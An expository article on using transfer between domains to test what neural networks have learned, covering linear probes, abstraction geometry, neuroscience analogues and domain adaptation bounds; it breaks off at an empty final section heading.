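# Transfer between domains as a test of what a neural network has learned

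## What a transfer test is and what it is meant to show

A transfer test is an experiment in which researchers train a neural network on one kind of data and then measure how well it performs on another kind. Often they leave the network unchanged and train only a small classifier on its internal activations. The aim is to find out what the network has learned. High accuracy on data like the training data reveals little about this, because the network may have learned either the intended concept or some regularity that happened to accompany it. A second kind of data can help distinguish the two because, as An, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, surface patterns belong to the particulars of one task, such as its vocabulary, while an abstract concept remains useful when those particulars change. Transfer also matters in practice because many methods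 for monitoring or steering language models rely on a classifier that has found a direction for some concept, and such a classifier is of little use if it stops working on inputs unlike those it was fitted to.

In an example adapted from *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026), each picture shows one square or circle, in red or blue, and a network has to classify the pictures by shape. For every picture, each layer computes a vector of activations, called the picture's *representation* at that layer. To see whether a layer carries information about shape, researchers freeze the network's weights and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict shape from the representation. Most probes are linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so the weights define a single direction in the space of representations.

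A *domain* is a distribution of inputs with a common form or origin. The red pictures are one domain and the blue pictures are another. In published work the domains usually differ more, as photographs and sketches do, or prompts in two formats. Researchers train in the *source* domain and test in the *target* domain. If they fit a shape probe to red pictures and test it on blue ones, red is the source and blue is the target. An *encoding* is the set of symbols or the format in which a task is written, and it can change while the underlying rule stays the same. A text version of the example might describe a picture as "red square", or replace each word with an arbitrary token to give "vo kip". The right answer depends on the second word in both encodings.

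### Invariance, equivariance and abstraction

When transfer succeeds, people often say that the network "ignores" the domain, or that its representation "does not depend on" the domain. These descriptions can mean several things, and what a test can show depends on which meaning is intended.

In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) call a representation $g$ *invariant* to a transformation $t$ if $g(t(x)) = g(x)$ for every input $x$. If $t$ swaps red and blue, an invariant representation assigns a red square and its blue copy the same vector, so no probe could recover the colour from it. Trained networks need not meet this definition exactly, so Speicher and colleagues measure a degree of invariance. They take the average distance between the representations of two inputs that differ only in the transformation, and divide it by the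 average distance between the representations of two random inputs. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that apparent invariance on data very far from the training data could come from insensitivity to the input in general. Without the division, a network that produces almost the same vector for every input in an unfamiliar domain would look invariant to recolouring and to any other transformation there.

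*Equivariance* is the weaker property that the representation changes predictably when the input does. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, write it as $\phi(tx) \approx M_t\,\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is the representation, $t$ is a transformation of the input $x$, and the same map $M_t$ must work for every input. Invariance is the special case in which $M_t$ leaves the vector unchanged. They also require $M_t$ to be simple, for instance linear, because some map always exists when the representation keeps enough information to reconstruct the input.

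*Abstraction* concerns one variable at a time. A network represents shape abstractly if the direction that encodes shape is the same in every domain, even when the domain can still be read from the representation. The idea comes from neuroscience. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys and counted a variable as abstract when a linear decoder trained under some task conditions could read it under others. Yang and colleagues express the same idea as the angle between two difference vectors. For shape, one vector is the mean representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and the other is the same difference for blue shapes. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 when abstraction is perfect.

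A toy calculation separates the three properties. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a square and $-1$ for a circle, and let $c$ be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. Here are four representations a network might compute, with the fate of a probe that uses the difference between the red squares and the red circles as its direction:

| Representation | Invariant to recolouring | Colour readable | Cosine between shape directions | Red-trained probe on blue figures |
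|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(s)$ | yes | no | 1 | all correct |
| $(s,\ c)$ | no | yes | 1 | all correct |
| $(s,\ c,\ sc)$ | no | yes | 0 | chance |
| $(sc,\ c)$ | no | yes | −1 | all wrong |

All four are equivariant, since swapping the colours flips the sign of every coordinate that contains $c$. Equivariance alone therefore doesn't determine whether the probe will transfer. The representation $(s, c)$ is not invariant, because colour remains fully readable, but it encodes shape in the same way for both colours. Bernardi and colleagues explain why a brain or a network might use this arrangement. Clustering the conditions by one variable loses every other variable, whereas placing four conditions at the corners of a square leaves two variables abstract at once.

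In $(s, c, sc)$, the product term makes the shape direction depend on colour. A probe trained on both colours together would still classify shape perfectly from the first coordinate, so ordinary testing on held-out pictures would not reveal this dependence. Zeng and Wang (2026) therefore report ordinary decoding accuracy separately from cross-condition accuracy and the agreement of directions in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, which analyses Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models from 2024.

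The table also shows that a probe trained on red and tested on blue succeeds on $(s, c)$ just as it does on $(s)$. Its success can therefore support a claim of abstraction, but a claim of invariance needs a further measurement, such as a failed attempt to read the colour.

### What each protocol leaves free to learn

In the strictest protocol, researchers train a classifier on the source domain, freeze it, and test it on the target domain. This is *zero-shot transfer*, meaning that no training uses target data. Researchers use the target labels only for scoring, so the classifier's correct answers come from its training on the source, the network's earlier training, or a similarity between the two domains.

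A looser protocol freezes most of the network and refits a small part on the target, and the meaning of a success depends on which part is refitted. Speicher and colleagues freeze the representation, because retraining it would alter the invariances they want to study, and train a new linear output layer on the target task. An output layer fitted to blue figures would classify them perfectly from any of the four representations in the table, including $(sc, c)$, where the red-trained probe gets every one wrong. Success with a refitted output layer therefore shows that shape is linearly readable in the target, but not whether source and target share a direction.

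Researchers who change the encoding may instead refit the input embeddings, the table of vectors that a language model uses to convert each symbol into numbers. They hope that training only has to move the new vector for "kip" to where the old vector for "square" was, so that the frozen layers can apply the rule they already contain. But the embeddings have some capacity to learn the task themselves. In the coloured-figures task, a single symbol determines the answer, so training could give "kip" any vector that pushes the output towards "square", and the frozen layers would need no rule. This is harder when the answer depends on how several symbols combine.

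In full fine-tuning, every weight continues to train on the target. The final accuracy is weak evidence of transfer, because the network might have reached it from target data alone. Researchers therefore report a *transfer gain*, which is performance on the target after training on the source first, minus performance without the source. With plenty of target data, both networks may reach maximum accuracy, and the gain disappears regardless of what was learned from the source. An and colleagues therefore choose target training data too limited for a network to learn the whole rule from them.

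### The inference and its rivals

Whatever the protocol, the argument usually runs like this. If the network has the invariance, transfer should succeed. Transfer succeeds. So the network has the invariance. (For a carried-over probe, "abstraction" would be the more accurate word, and the logic is the same.)

This inference is deductively invalid because it affirms the consequent. It treats "if A then B" as though it were "if B then A", when B may have other causes. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find the same pattern in research that compares networks with brains, where researchers treat a model's correlation with human data as a reason to say that the model does what humans do. They give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and one digital. Both show the right time, but nobody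 can learn how one works by opening the other. Guest and Martin also criticize researchers for accepting the conditional when a model matches the data but tending to propose changes to the model when it fails, even though only a failed prediction allows a valid deduction from the conditional.

Even that deduction depends on the premise "if the network has the invariance, transfer should succeed", which is too simple. A representation that maps every picture to the same vector is invariant to recolouring but useless for telling squares from circles. The representation must also preserve what the task needs, and sometimes the task needs more than an invariant feature. *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-domain Generalization* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the relation "left of" in a video game. A unit that responds whenever one object is left of another, wherever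 they are on the screen, helps with a new game but is not enough, because its activity does not indicate which object is on the left.

A successful transfer still has some value as evidence despite these problems. Brain-imaging researchers have long faced the same difficulty when they infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. Poldrack (2006), *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, concluded that such inferences are deductively invalid but can still carry information. How much they carry depends on how selectively the region responds to that process. *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post by the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, discusses the rule that a hypothesis becomes more credible when one of its consequences turns out true. They point out that the rule fails if the rival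 hypotheses predict that consequence equally well. For example, seeing trains run every fifteen minutes is no evidence that today is Monday if they run that often all week.

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the network encodes shape alike in both colours, and $S$ the success of the transfer:

$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\neg H \mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \neg H)}$$

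Suppose $H$ starts at 50% and would produce success with probability 0.9. If success were also likely without $H$, at 0.8, then observing it raises $H$ only to about 53%. If success without $H$ had a probability of 0.1, the same observation would raise $H$ to 90%. Almost everything depends on $P(S \mid \neg H)$, and so on the other ways in which a transfer can succeed:

- The inputs may already have been aligned, with nearly the same difference between square and circle in the raw data of both domains; Yang and colleagues prove for a minimal linear network that suitable input geometry is enough to make shape perfectly abstract by the end of training.
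- The domains may share surface statistics, regularities of form that predict the label without the concept, as when squares cover more pixels than circles in both colours and a classifier needs only to measure area.
- Training on the source may have left the weights at a better starting point for optimisation, from which the network would learn many tasks faster, related or not.
- The network may have seen the target during its earlier training, so that the domain was new to the probe and old to the network.
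- The labels may be tied to format, as when every square comes with its caption above the picture and every circle with its caption below, and the probe separates the two layouts.

These rival explanations apply to some protocols more than others. A better starting point may well explain a gain after fine-tuning, but it cannot explain why a classifier carried over unchanged succeeds, because nothing is optimised on the target. Aligned inputs are a concern mainly for the carried-over classifier, which might have transferred just as well if it had been trained on raw pixels or on the features of an untrained network.

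Researchers lower $P(S \mid \neg H)$ with *controls*. A control is a second experiment that keeps a suspected alternative cause and removes the intended one, or the reverse. To test area, they can show the classifier large and small blobs of no definite shape. If it sorts them into "squares" and "circles" by size, then area was enough to produce the original result, though shape may also have contributed. Or they can redraw the figures so that squares and circles cover the same number of pixels and run the transfer again. If the classifier still succeeds, area cannot be the reason for that success, but any of the other four alternative causes still could be.

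## Training a classifier in one domain and testing it in another

Yang and colleagues derive a formula for a probe's accuracy when researchers fit it to red pictures and apply it unchanged to blue ones. The accuracy depends on a few geometric quantities, not just on whether the two domains share a direction.

### From directions to accuracy

Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the class mean (the average representation) of the red squares minus that of the red circles, and let $u_{\text{blue}}$ be the same difference among the blue pictures. These are the two shape directions whose cosine measures abstraction:

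$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}$$

The probe is the red direction scaled to length one, $\hat w = u_{\text{red}}/\|u_{\text{red}}\|$. To classify a blue picture, Yang and colleagues first subtract the midpoint between the two blue class means from its vector. They then project the result onto $\hat w$ and call the picture a square if the score is positive. The blue squares have an average score of $+\alpha\|u_{\text{blue}}\|/2$ and the blue circles have an average score of $-\alpha\|u_{\text{blue}}\|/2$, so the probe picks up the difference between the blue shapes only after a factor of $\alpha$ has shrunk it. Individual pictures scatter around these averages with a standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{blue}}$. If the scatter is roughly Gaussian, the error rate is

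$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\alpha\,\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma_{\text{blue}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

Let $R$ stand for $\|u_{\text{blue}}\|/2\sigma_{\text{blue}}$, which is half the distance between the blue squares and the blue circles, measured in units of the scatter. The accuracy depends only on the product of $\alpha$ and $R$:

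| $R$ | $\alpha$ | Angle between the directions | Accuracy on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0° | 97.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60° | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 120° | 15.9% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 73° | 96.4% |

In the last row the two directions are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, and only 9% of the squared length of $u_{\text{blue}}$ lies along the red direction. The probe still gets 96.4% of the blue pictures right, because the blue shapes are so far apart that a small share of the distance is enough to separate them. High transfer accuracy therefore shows that the two domains' directions overlap somewhat, but not that the domains have a common direction. Even some overlap is unlikely to be an accident in a large layer, because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

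The same problem affects comparisons between layers or models. Suppose one layer has $\alpha = 0.9$ and $R = 1.5$, and another has $\alpha = 0.3$ and $R = 6$. The probe transfers with 91.1% accuracy in the first and 96.4% in the second, so ranking layers by accuracy favors the one where the directions have less in common. Reporting $\alpha$ as well fixes this, and it takes little extra work because scoring the transfer already requires labels for both domains.

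An experiment by Yang and colleagues on Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, illustrates how loosely the two quantities can be linked in practice. They used 18 bilingual concepts, such as English versus Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "Man" and "Hombre". Their theory predicts that nonlinear functions weaken abstraction, so they replaced the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block just before the measured activations with one that leaves its input unchanged. $\alpha$ rose for all 18 concepts, but the accuracy of the transferred probes rose by only about one percentage point on average. The formula gives a small gain like this when $R$ is large and accuracy is already near its ceiling.

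### When only the threshold has moved

The formula assumes that the blue scores are centred on the blue pictures' own midpoint. A probe that keeps the threshold it learned on red can fail even when $\alpha = 1$. Take the representation $(s + 2c,\ c)$, with $s = \pm 1$ for shape and $c = \pm 1$ for colour as before. The first coordinate is 3 for red squares and 1 for red circles, so the probe puts its threshold at 2. The coordinate is −1 for blue squares and −3 for blue circles. The probe therefore classifies every blue picture as a circle and is 50% accurate, although the difference between square and circle is the same vector in both colours.

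Let $\delta$ be the distance the blue midpoint has moved along $\hat w$ from the red one. With scatter, the accuracy is $\Phi(\alpha R + \delta/\sigma_{\text{blue}})$ for squares and $\Phi(\alpha R - \delta/\sigma_{\text{blue}})$ for circles. If $R = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 4\sigma_{\text{blue}}$, the probe recognises nearly all the squares but only 2.3% of the circles, so its overall accuracy falls from 97.7% to about 51%.

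AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a random square above a random circle. A shift adds the same amount to both scores and cancels, so AUROC stays at 0.998 in this example. Under the assumptions of the formula, it equals $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,\alpha R)$, which is 0.5 when the directions are perpendicular and below 0.5 when they point in opposite ways. But AUROC depends on the same product of $\alpha$ and $R$ as accuracy does. It is 0.995 for the last row of the table, so a high AUROC is no better evidence of a common direction than high accuracy is. A classifier in use also needs a threshold, so the collapsed accuracy is the relevant measure of whether a monitor would work on new inputs without adjustment.

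Centring the scores on the target also works, but it uses target data. Finding the midpoint between the two classes requires target labels, although the average of all the unlabelled blue pictures gives the same point when the classes are equally common. Otherwise, the average moves towards the larger class. With $R = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and 90% squares, a probe centred on that average would misclassify about a third of the squares.

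If the test set is balanced and both classes scatter equally, a shifted threshold can lower accuracy to 50% but no further. Accuracy well below 50% therefore points to a negative $\alpha$, meaning that the direction has reversed.

The formula also assumes a probe whose direction is the difference between the two class means. Logistic regression and support vector machines, which are more common, give less weight to noisy dimensions, so the cosine between two fitted probes can differ from $\alpha$. Work on truth probes in language models has therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes the covariance of the data into account.

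### Cross-condition generalization

Bernardi and colleagues, whose recordings in monkeys supplied the idea of abstraction, had more than two domains. On each trial, their two monkeys saw one of four fractal images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a reward for two of the images but not for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image switched without warning. This created two contexts, and nothing visible in the analyzed trials showed which one applied. The monkeys still kept track of the context. Once they had encountered the new rule with one image, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch.

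Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. One split corresponds to context, another to whether a reward follows (value), and a third to the correct action. For each split, Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear decoder on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining two. They averaged the accuracy over all choices of training conditions and called the result *cross-condition generalization performance*, or CCGP.

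Their second measure, the *parallelism score*, extends $\alpha$ to more conditions. It pairs each condition on one side of a split with a condition on the other, computes the four difference vectors, and averages the cosines between them. The score is the highest average over all 24 pairings.

Choosing the highest of 24 values inflates the score even for pure noise, so the chance level is above zero. Bernardi and colleagues estimated this level by shuffling the condition labels separately for every neuron and repeating the whole calculation. For CCGP, they used a different null model, which moved the average response for each condition to a random position while keeping the overall spread of the averages and much of the structure of the noise around them. A decoder trained on all eight conditions can usually still read the context from such a random arrangement. Beating this null model therefore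 requires the neurons to arrange information about context in a consistent way, in addition to carrying it.

The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Just before an image appeared, CCGP for the context and the value of the previous trial was above chance in all three areas. CCGP for the previous action was above chance only in the two prefrontal areas, although an ordinary decoder could read the action from the hippocampus too. The extra measure is needed because areas with similar decoding accuracy can differ in CCGP. An ordinary decoder read context with about 0.9 accuracy both in the anterior cingulate before the image and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after it, but CCGP was about 0.8 in the first case and at chance in the second.

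Bernardi and colleagues also tested their measures on an artificial network, where they knew which variables should be abstract. They trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. A decoder could read all 35 splits of the digits into two groups of four from the last hidden layer almost perfectly, but CCGP and the parallelism score were above chance only for the two splits the network had learned to report.

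Their evidence that this geometry matters for behaviour is weaker. CCGP for context was significantly lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and about 0.07 in the other two areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by between 0.05 and 0.07, but those estimates were much noisier and the difference was not significant. The results therefore do not establish that errors go with a loss of abstraction in particular, rather than a general loss of information about context.

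A high parallelism score does not guarantee a high CCGP, as the error formula shows. The test conditions may lie closer together than the training conditions, which reduces $R$. The directions for two variables may also not be perpendicular, so the conditions form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle. This shifts the threshold, as before, because colour is partly encoded along the shape direction. Noise can also tilt the fitted decoder away from the difference between the means.

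Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, applied CCGP to 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients. The patients used a joystick to chase prey across a screen, often with two prey to choose from. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the neurons whether the patient's avatar was on the left or the right. It scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey that the patient was chasing and 0.32 when applied to the other prey. Both scores were far from those obtained with shuffled labels. A classifier trained on where the patient was looking scored 0.79 on the avatar's position.

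Chericoni and colleagues interpret the accuracy of 0.32 as generalization along an inverted axis and compare the two maps to a photograph and its negative. The negative $\alpha$ suggests that the two codes are related, but this relation is not abstraction in the sense used here, because a classifier trained in one domain and applied unchanged in the other is wrong about two times in three.

The classifier could have transferred successfully even if the neurons did not encode the prey at all. In a chase, the avatar and its prey will often be on the same side of the screen, so much of the activity recorded while the prey was on the left would also have been recorded while the avatar was on the left. Chericoni and colleagues separate correlated positions statistically when they model single neurons. But shuffling the labels removes both this coincidence and any shared code, so either could produce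 a score far from the shuffled ones.

### Training on several tasks

The digit network became abstract for the two variables it had to report. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied how this depends on the number of tasks. They began with five continuous variables and scrambled them into an input that was not abstract. Each input unit responded to particular combinations of the variables, and only about 4% of the units were active for any one stimulus. A classifier trained on one half of the variables' range performed much worse when tested on the other half.

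Johnston and Fusi then trained networks on these inputs to perform random two-way classifications, each of which divided the space of the five variables with a flat boundary. With one task, activity in the layer before the output collapsed onto a line and retained little information beyond the answer. With two tasks, an abstract representation of two combinations of the variables began to appear. The representation became fully abstract once there were at least as many tasks as variables. This is plausibly because one task requires only one number, whereas the easiest way to support many different boundaries through the same space is to keep a linear copy of that space.

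Johnston and Fusi's experiment supports a conclusion about training because they made the same measurement on the inputs and found poor generalization. Most transfer experiments use photographs or text without first scrambling their geometry.

### Raw inputs and untrained networks

Yang and colleagues' theory makes it possible to calculate how much of the final geometry comes from the inputs. They divide the variation between the four class means into a part that follows shape, a part that follows colour, and a part that follows the product of the two. Only the product part makes the shape direction differ between colours. The ratio $\nu$ is the strength of the product part divided by the strength of the shape part, both measured as variances, and it determines the cosine:

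$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}$$

This gives the cosines already found for $(s, c)$, where $\nu = 0$, and for $(s, c, sc)$, where $\nu = 1$.

The raw inputs have such a ratio, $\nu_x$, and so do the output vectors that the network learns to produce, $\nu_y$. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that the hidden representation ends training at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

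If $\nu_x = \nu_y = 0.25$, the trained network ends at $\alpha_\infty = 0.6$, the same value that the raw inputs start with, $\alpha = (1 - 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6$. A probe on the trained network may transfer well even though the common part of the two directions is no larger than it was in the pixels.

By this law, training raises $\alpha$ above its value for the inputs only if $\nu_y$ is smaller than $\nu_x$. If the network has one output for shape and another for colour, then $\nu_y = 0$ and $\alpha_\infty = 1$. If it has a separate output for each of the four coloured figures, then $\nu_y = 1$, and an $\alpha$ of 0.6 in the inputs falls to 0.33, so the shape directions are less alike after training than in the raw data. When the theory is extended to deeper linear networks, additional layers bring the final representation closer to the geometry of the outputs. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 for both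 the inputs and the outputs, adding layers does not change the result.

The law describes the end of training. With small initial weights, $\alpha$ can rise almost to 1 and stay there for a long time before it falls back, so a measurement taken partway through can differ greatly from the final value. The proof also depends on strong assumptions, including four balanced classes and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden representation. Yang and colleagues find that the final geometry of ReLU networks depends more on the inputs and less on the outputs than that of linear networks. Measuring the inputs is therefore more important for ReLU networks.

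A transfer test on a trained network therefore needs at least two baselines. In one, researchers fit the same kind of probe to the raw inputs, such as pixels or word counts, and transfer it between the same domains. In the other, they fit the probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. In the theory, both baselines give the same result, because a wide layer of random linear weights preserves the geometry of its inputs and also starts at 0.6. They can differ in real architectures. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image and often pools the results over neighbouring positions, which gives it some tolerance to movement before any training. Researchers who compared the trained network only with pixels would attribute that tolerance to learning. Neither baseline replaces a control task, in which researchers train a probe on arbitrary labels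 to measure how much it can memorise by itself.

These comparisons should include $\alpha$ as well as accuracy. Suppose an untrained network has $\alpha = 0.6$ and $R = 1$, and training raises $R$ to 4 without changing $\alpha$. Transfer accuracy rises from 72.6% to 99.2%. The trained network beats the baseline because it has learned to separate squares from circles more widely within each colour, but the two shape directions are no better aligned than before.

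With animals, researchers can get a similar baseline by recording before the task is familiar. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares two sets of stimuli that signalled the same two contexts with different colours (blue and green in one set, pink and khaki in the other). Early in learning, a neuron's preference for one context in the first set did not predict its preference in the second (correlation −0.15, not significant). At the end of learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set could read the context in the other. The colours were the same throughout, so any resemblance between them cannot explain the change.

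Researchers need the untrained baseline just as much when they compare whole representations instead of single directions. Two common measures, representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment, calculate how similar each network's representations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the resulting tables between networks. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that such measures give high similarity scores even to completely random networks. Inputs that resemble each other tend to receive similar representations in any network, so both tables share a pattern that neither network had to learn. Cui and colleagues correct for this by using regression to remove the similarities between the raw inputs from each table before comparing the two.

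## What domain adaptation theory says about invariance and transfer

All the comparisons so far use a network's representation as training left it. *Domain adaptation*, a field of machine learning, deliberately changes the representation so that a classifier will work in a target domain with few or no labels. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter. An engineer has plenty of labelled email from current users and wants the filter to work for a new user, who receives different email and has marked little or none of it as spam. *Unsupervised* domain adaptation trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

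Domain adaptation and transfer tests have different aims, so the same accuracy can mean different things for each. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) summarises earlier results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, which lays such digits over random photographs. Networks trained only on the plain digits classified more than 55% of the MNIST-M images correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. Adding unlabelled MNIST-M images to the training raised this to more than 80%, and training on MNIST-M labels raised it to more than 95%. An engineer who wants a classifier for MNIST-M would value the improvement to 80%, but only the 55% measures what the network learned from the plain digits, because MNIST-M images helped shape the representation behind the higher figure.

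Researchers often argue that a representation will transfer because it looks similar in both domains. They can still use the theory to check this argument by identifying what else must be true for the conclusion to follow.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues consider a set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, for example all the linear ones. They prove that every classifier $h$ in the set satisfies

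$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of $h$ on the source and on the target.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much the disagreement between classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can change from one domain to the other. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 2.

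The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well in both domains.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier whose source and target errors sum to $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

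Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the divergence because measuring how often two classifiers disagree requires no labels. In practice, researchers train a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. For a simpler version of the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues show that the estimate is $2(1 - e)$, where $e$ is the sum of the domain classifier's error rates on the two domains. The estimate is 2 if the domain classifier is perfect and 0 if it performs at chance.

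Estimating $\lambda$, in contrast, requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small $\lambda$ as the relevant case for adaptation, which is reasonable for spam because users mostly agree on what spam is. In a diagnostic experiment, assuming a small $\lambda$ would presuppose much of what the experiment is meant to test, which is whether one rule works in both domains.

### Making the domains indistinguishable

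The bound seems to suggest finding a representation in which the source error and the divergence are both small. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin et al., 2015) proposed a popular way to do this. The lower part of the network computes the representation, which feeds two classifiers. One predicts the label of source inputs, and the other predicts whether an input came from the source or the target. Between the representation and the domain classifier sits a *gradient reversal layer*, which passes activations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation. Each training step therefore improves the domain classifier while changing the representation in a direction that makes that classifier worse. If training succeeds, the representation can be used to predict the source labels but no longer to predict which domain an input came from.

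This lowers the first two terms of the bound and leaves $\lambda$ uncontrolled. $\lambda$ also changes during training, because a classifier on top of the representation can only use what the representation retains. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting classifiers to one fixed representation can never increase the divergence or decrease $\lambda$. The two terms that researchers can measure may therefore fall while $\lambda$ rises.

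Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how bad this can get with inputs that are single numbers. Source inputs are uniform on $[-1, 0]$ and have label 1 above $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Target inputs are uniform on $[1, 2]$ and have label 1 below $\tfrac{3}{2}$. A classifier that answers 1 between $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{3}{2}$ is right everywhere in both domains, so $\lambda = 0$. Now let the representation add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input:

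$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \le 0 \\ x - 1 & \text{if } x > 0 \end{cases}$$

Both domains are now uniform on $[0, 1]$, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But the source input $-0.25$, with label 1, and the target input $1.75$, with label 0, both map to $0.75$. The labels conflict like this at every point, because the source label is 1 in the upper half of the interval and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any prediction at a point is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other, and a classifier with zero source error has a target error of 100%. The bound still holds because $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1.

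The same problem arises with the coloured figures. A representation that consists only of the product $sc$ of shape and colour is $+1$ for half of the red pictures and half of the blue ones, so it does not reveal the colour. But a probe trained on red pictures gets every blue picture wrong, as with $(sc,\ c)$.

This result is compatible with the idea that invariance helps transfer, because "domain-invariant" has a weaker meaning in this literature than the definition $g(t(x)) = g(x)$. It requires only that the representations have the same distribution in both domains. The product $sc$ meets that condition, even though recolouring a picture flips the product's sign. The reversal cannot happen under the stricter definition if $t$ turns source inputs into target inputs without changing their labels. Since $h(g(t(x))) = h(g(x))$, a classifier $h$ that is right about $x$ is also right about $t(x)$,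 so the target error equals the source error. Adversarial training on unlabelled data cannot directly optimise for this stricter invariance, because the data does not show which target picture is the recoloured copy of which source picture.

### When the labels are not equally common

The labels in this counterexample are equally frequent in both domains. If the frequencies differ, any classifier that uses a representation with matched distributions must make some errors. Suppose 90% of the red pictures are squares but only 50% of the blue ones. If the representation has the same distribution in both domains, a classifier that uses it must answer "square" equally often in both. If it answers "square" for 90% of the pictures in each domain, it is wrong about at least 40% of the blue ones. At 50%, it is wrong about at least 40% of the red ones. At any rate in between, it makes errors in both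 domains, and the two error rates still add up to at least 40%.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound, which also covers representations that match only partly:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}^{\,Y} - d_{JS}^{\,Z}\right)^2$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. $d_{JS}^{\,Y}$ compares the label frequencies of the two domains, and $d_{JS}^{\,Z}$ compares their representations. The inequality applies when $d_{JS}^{\,Y}$ is at least as large as $d_{JS}^{\,Z}$. For the 90% and 50% example with perfectly matched representations, it guarantees a total error of at least about 7%, far below the 40% from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight, and in their example on $[0, 1]$ it gives 0 although the true total is 1.

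*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that match distributions while minimising the source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. This is a fair criticism of the guarantee, but it does not mean such methods always do harm. Better matching raises the lowest possible error, but a network that starts far above this minimum can still improve for a while.

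Zhao and colleagues observed roughly this pattern when they applied domain-adversarial training to three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In four source–target pairs, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The decline is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it, because the collections also differ in many other ways. It does show that source accuracy and a well-matched representation are poor guides for deciding when to stop training.

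### What a representation discards

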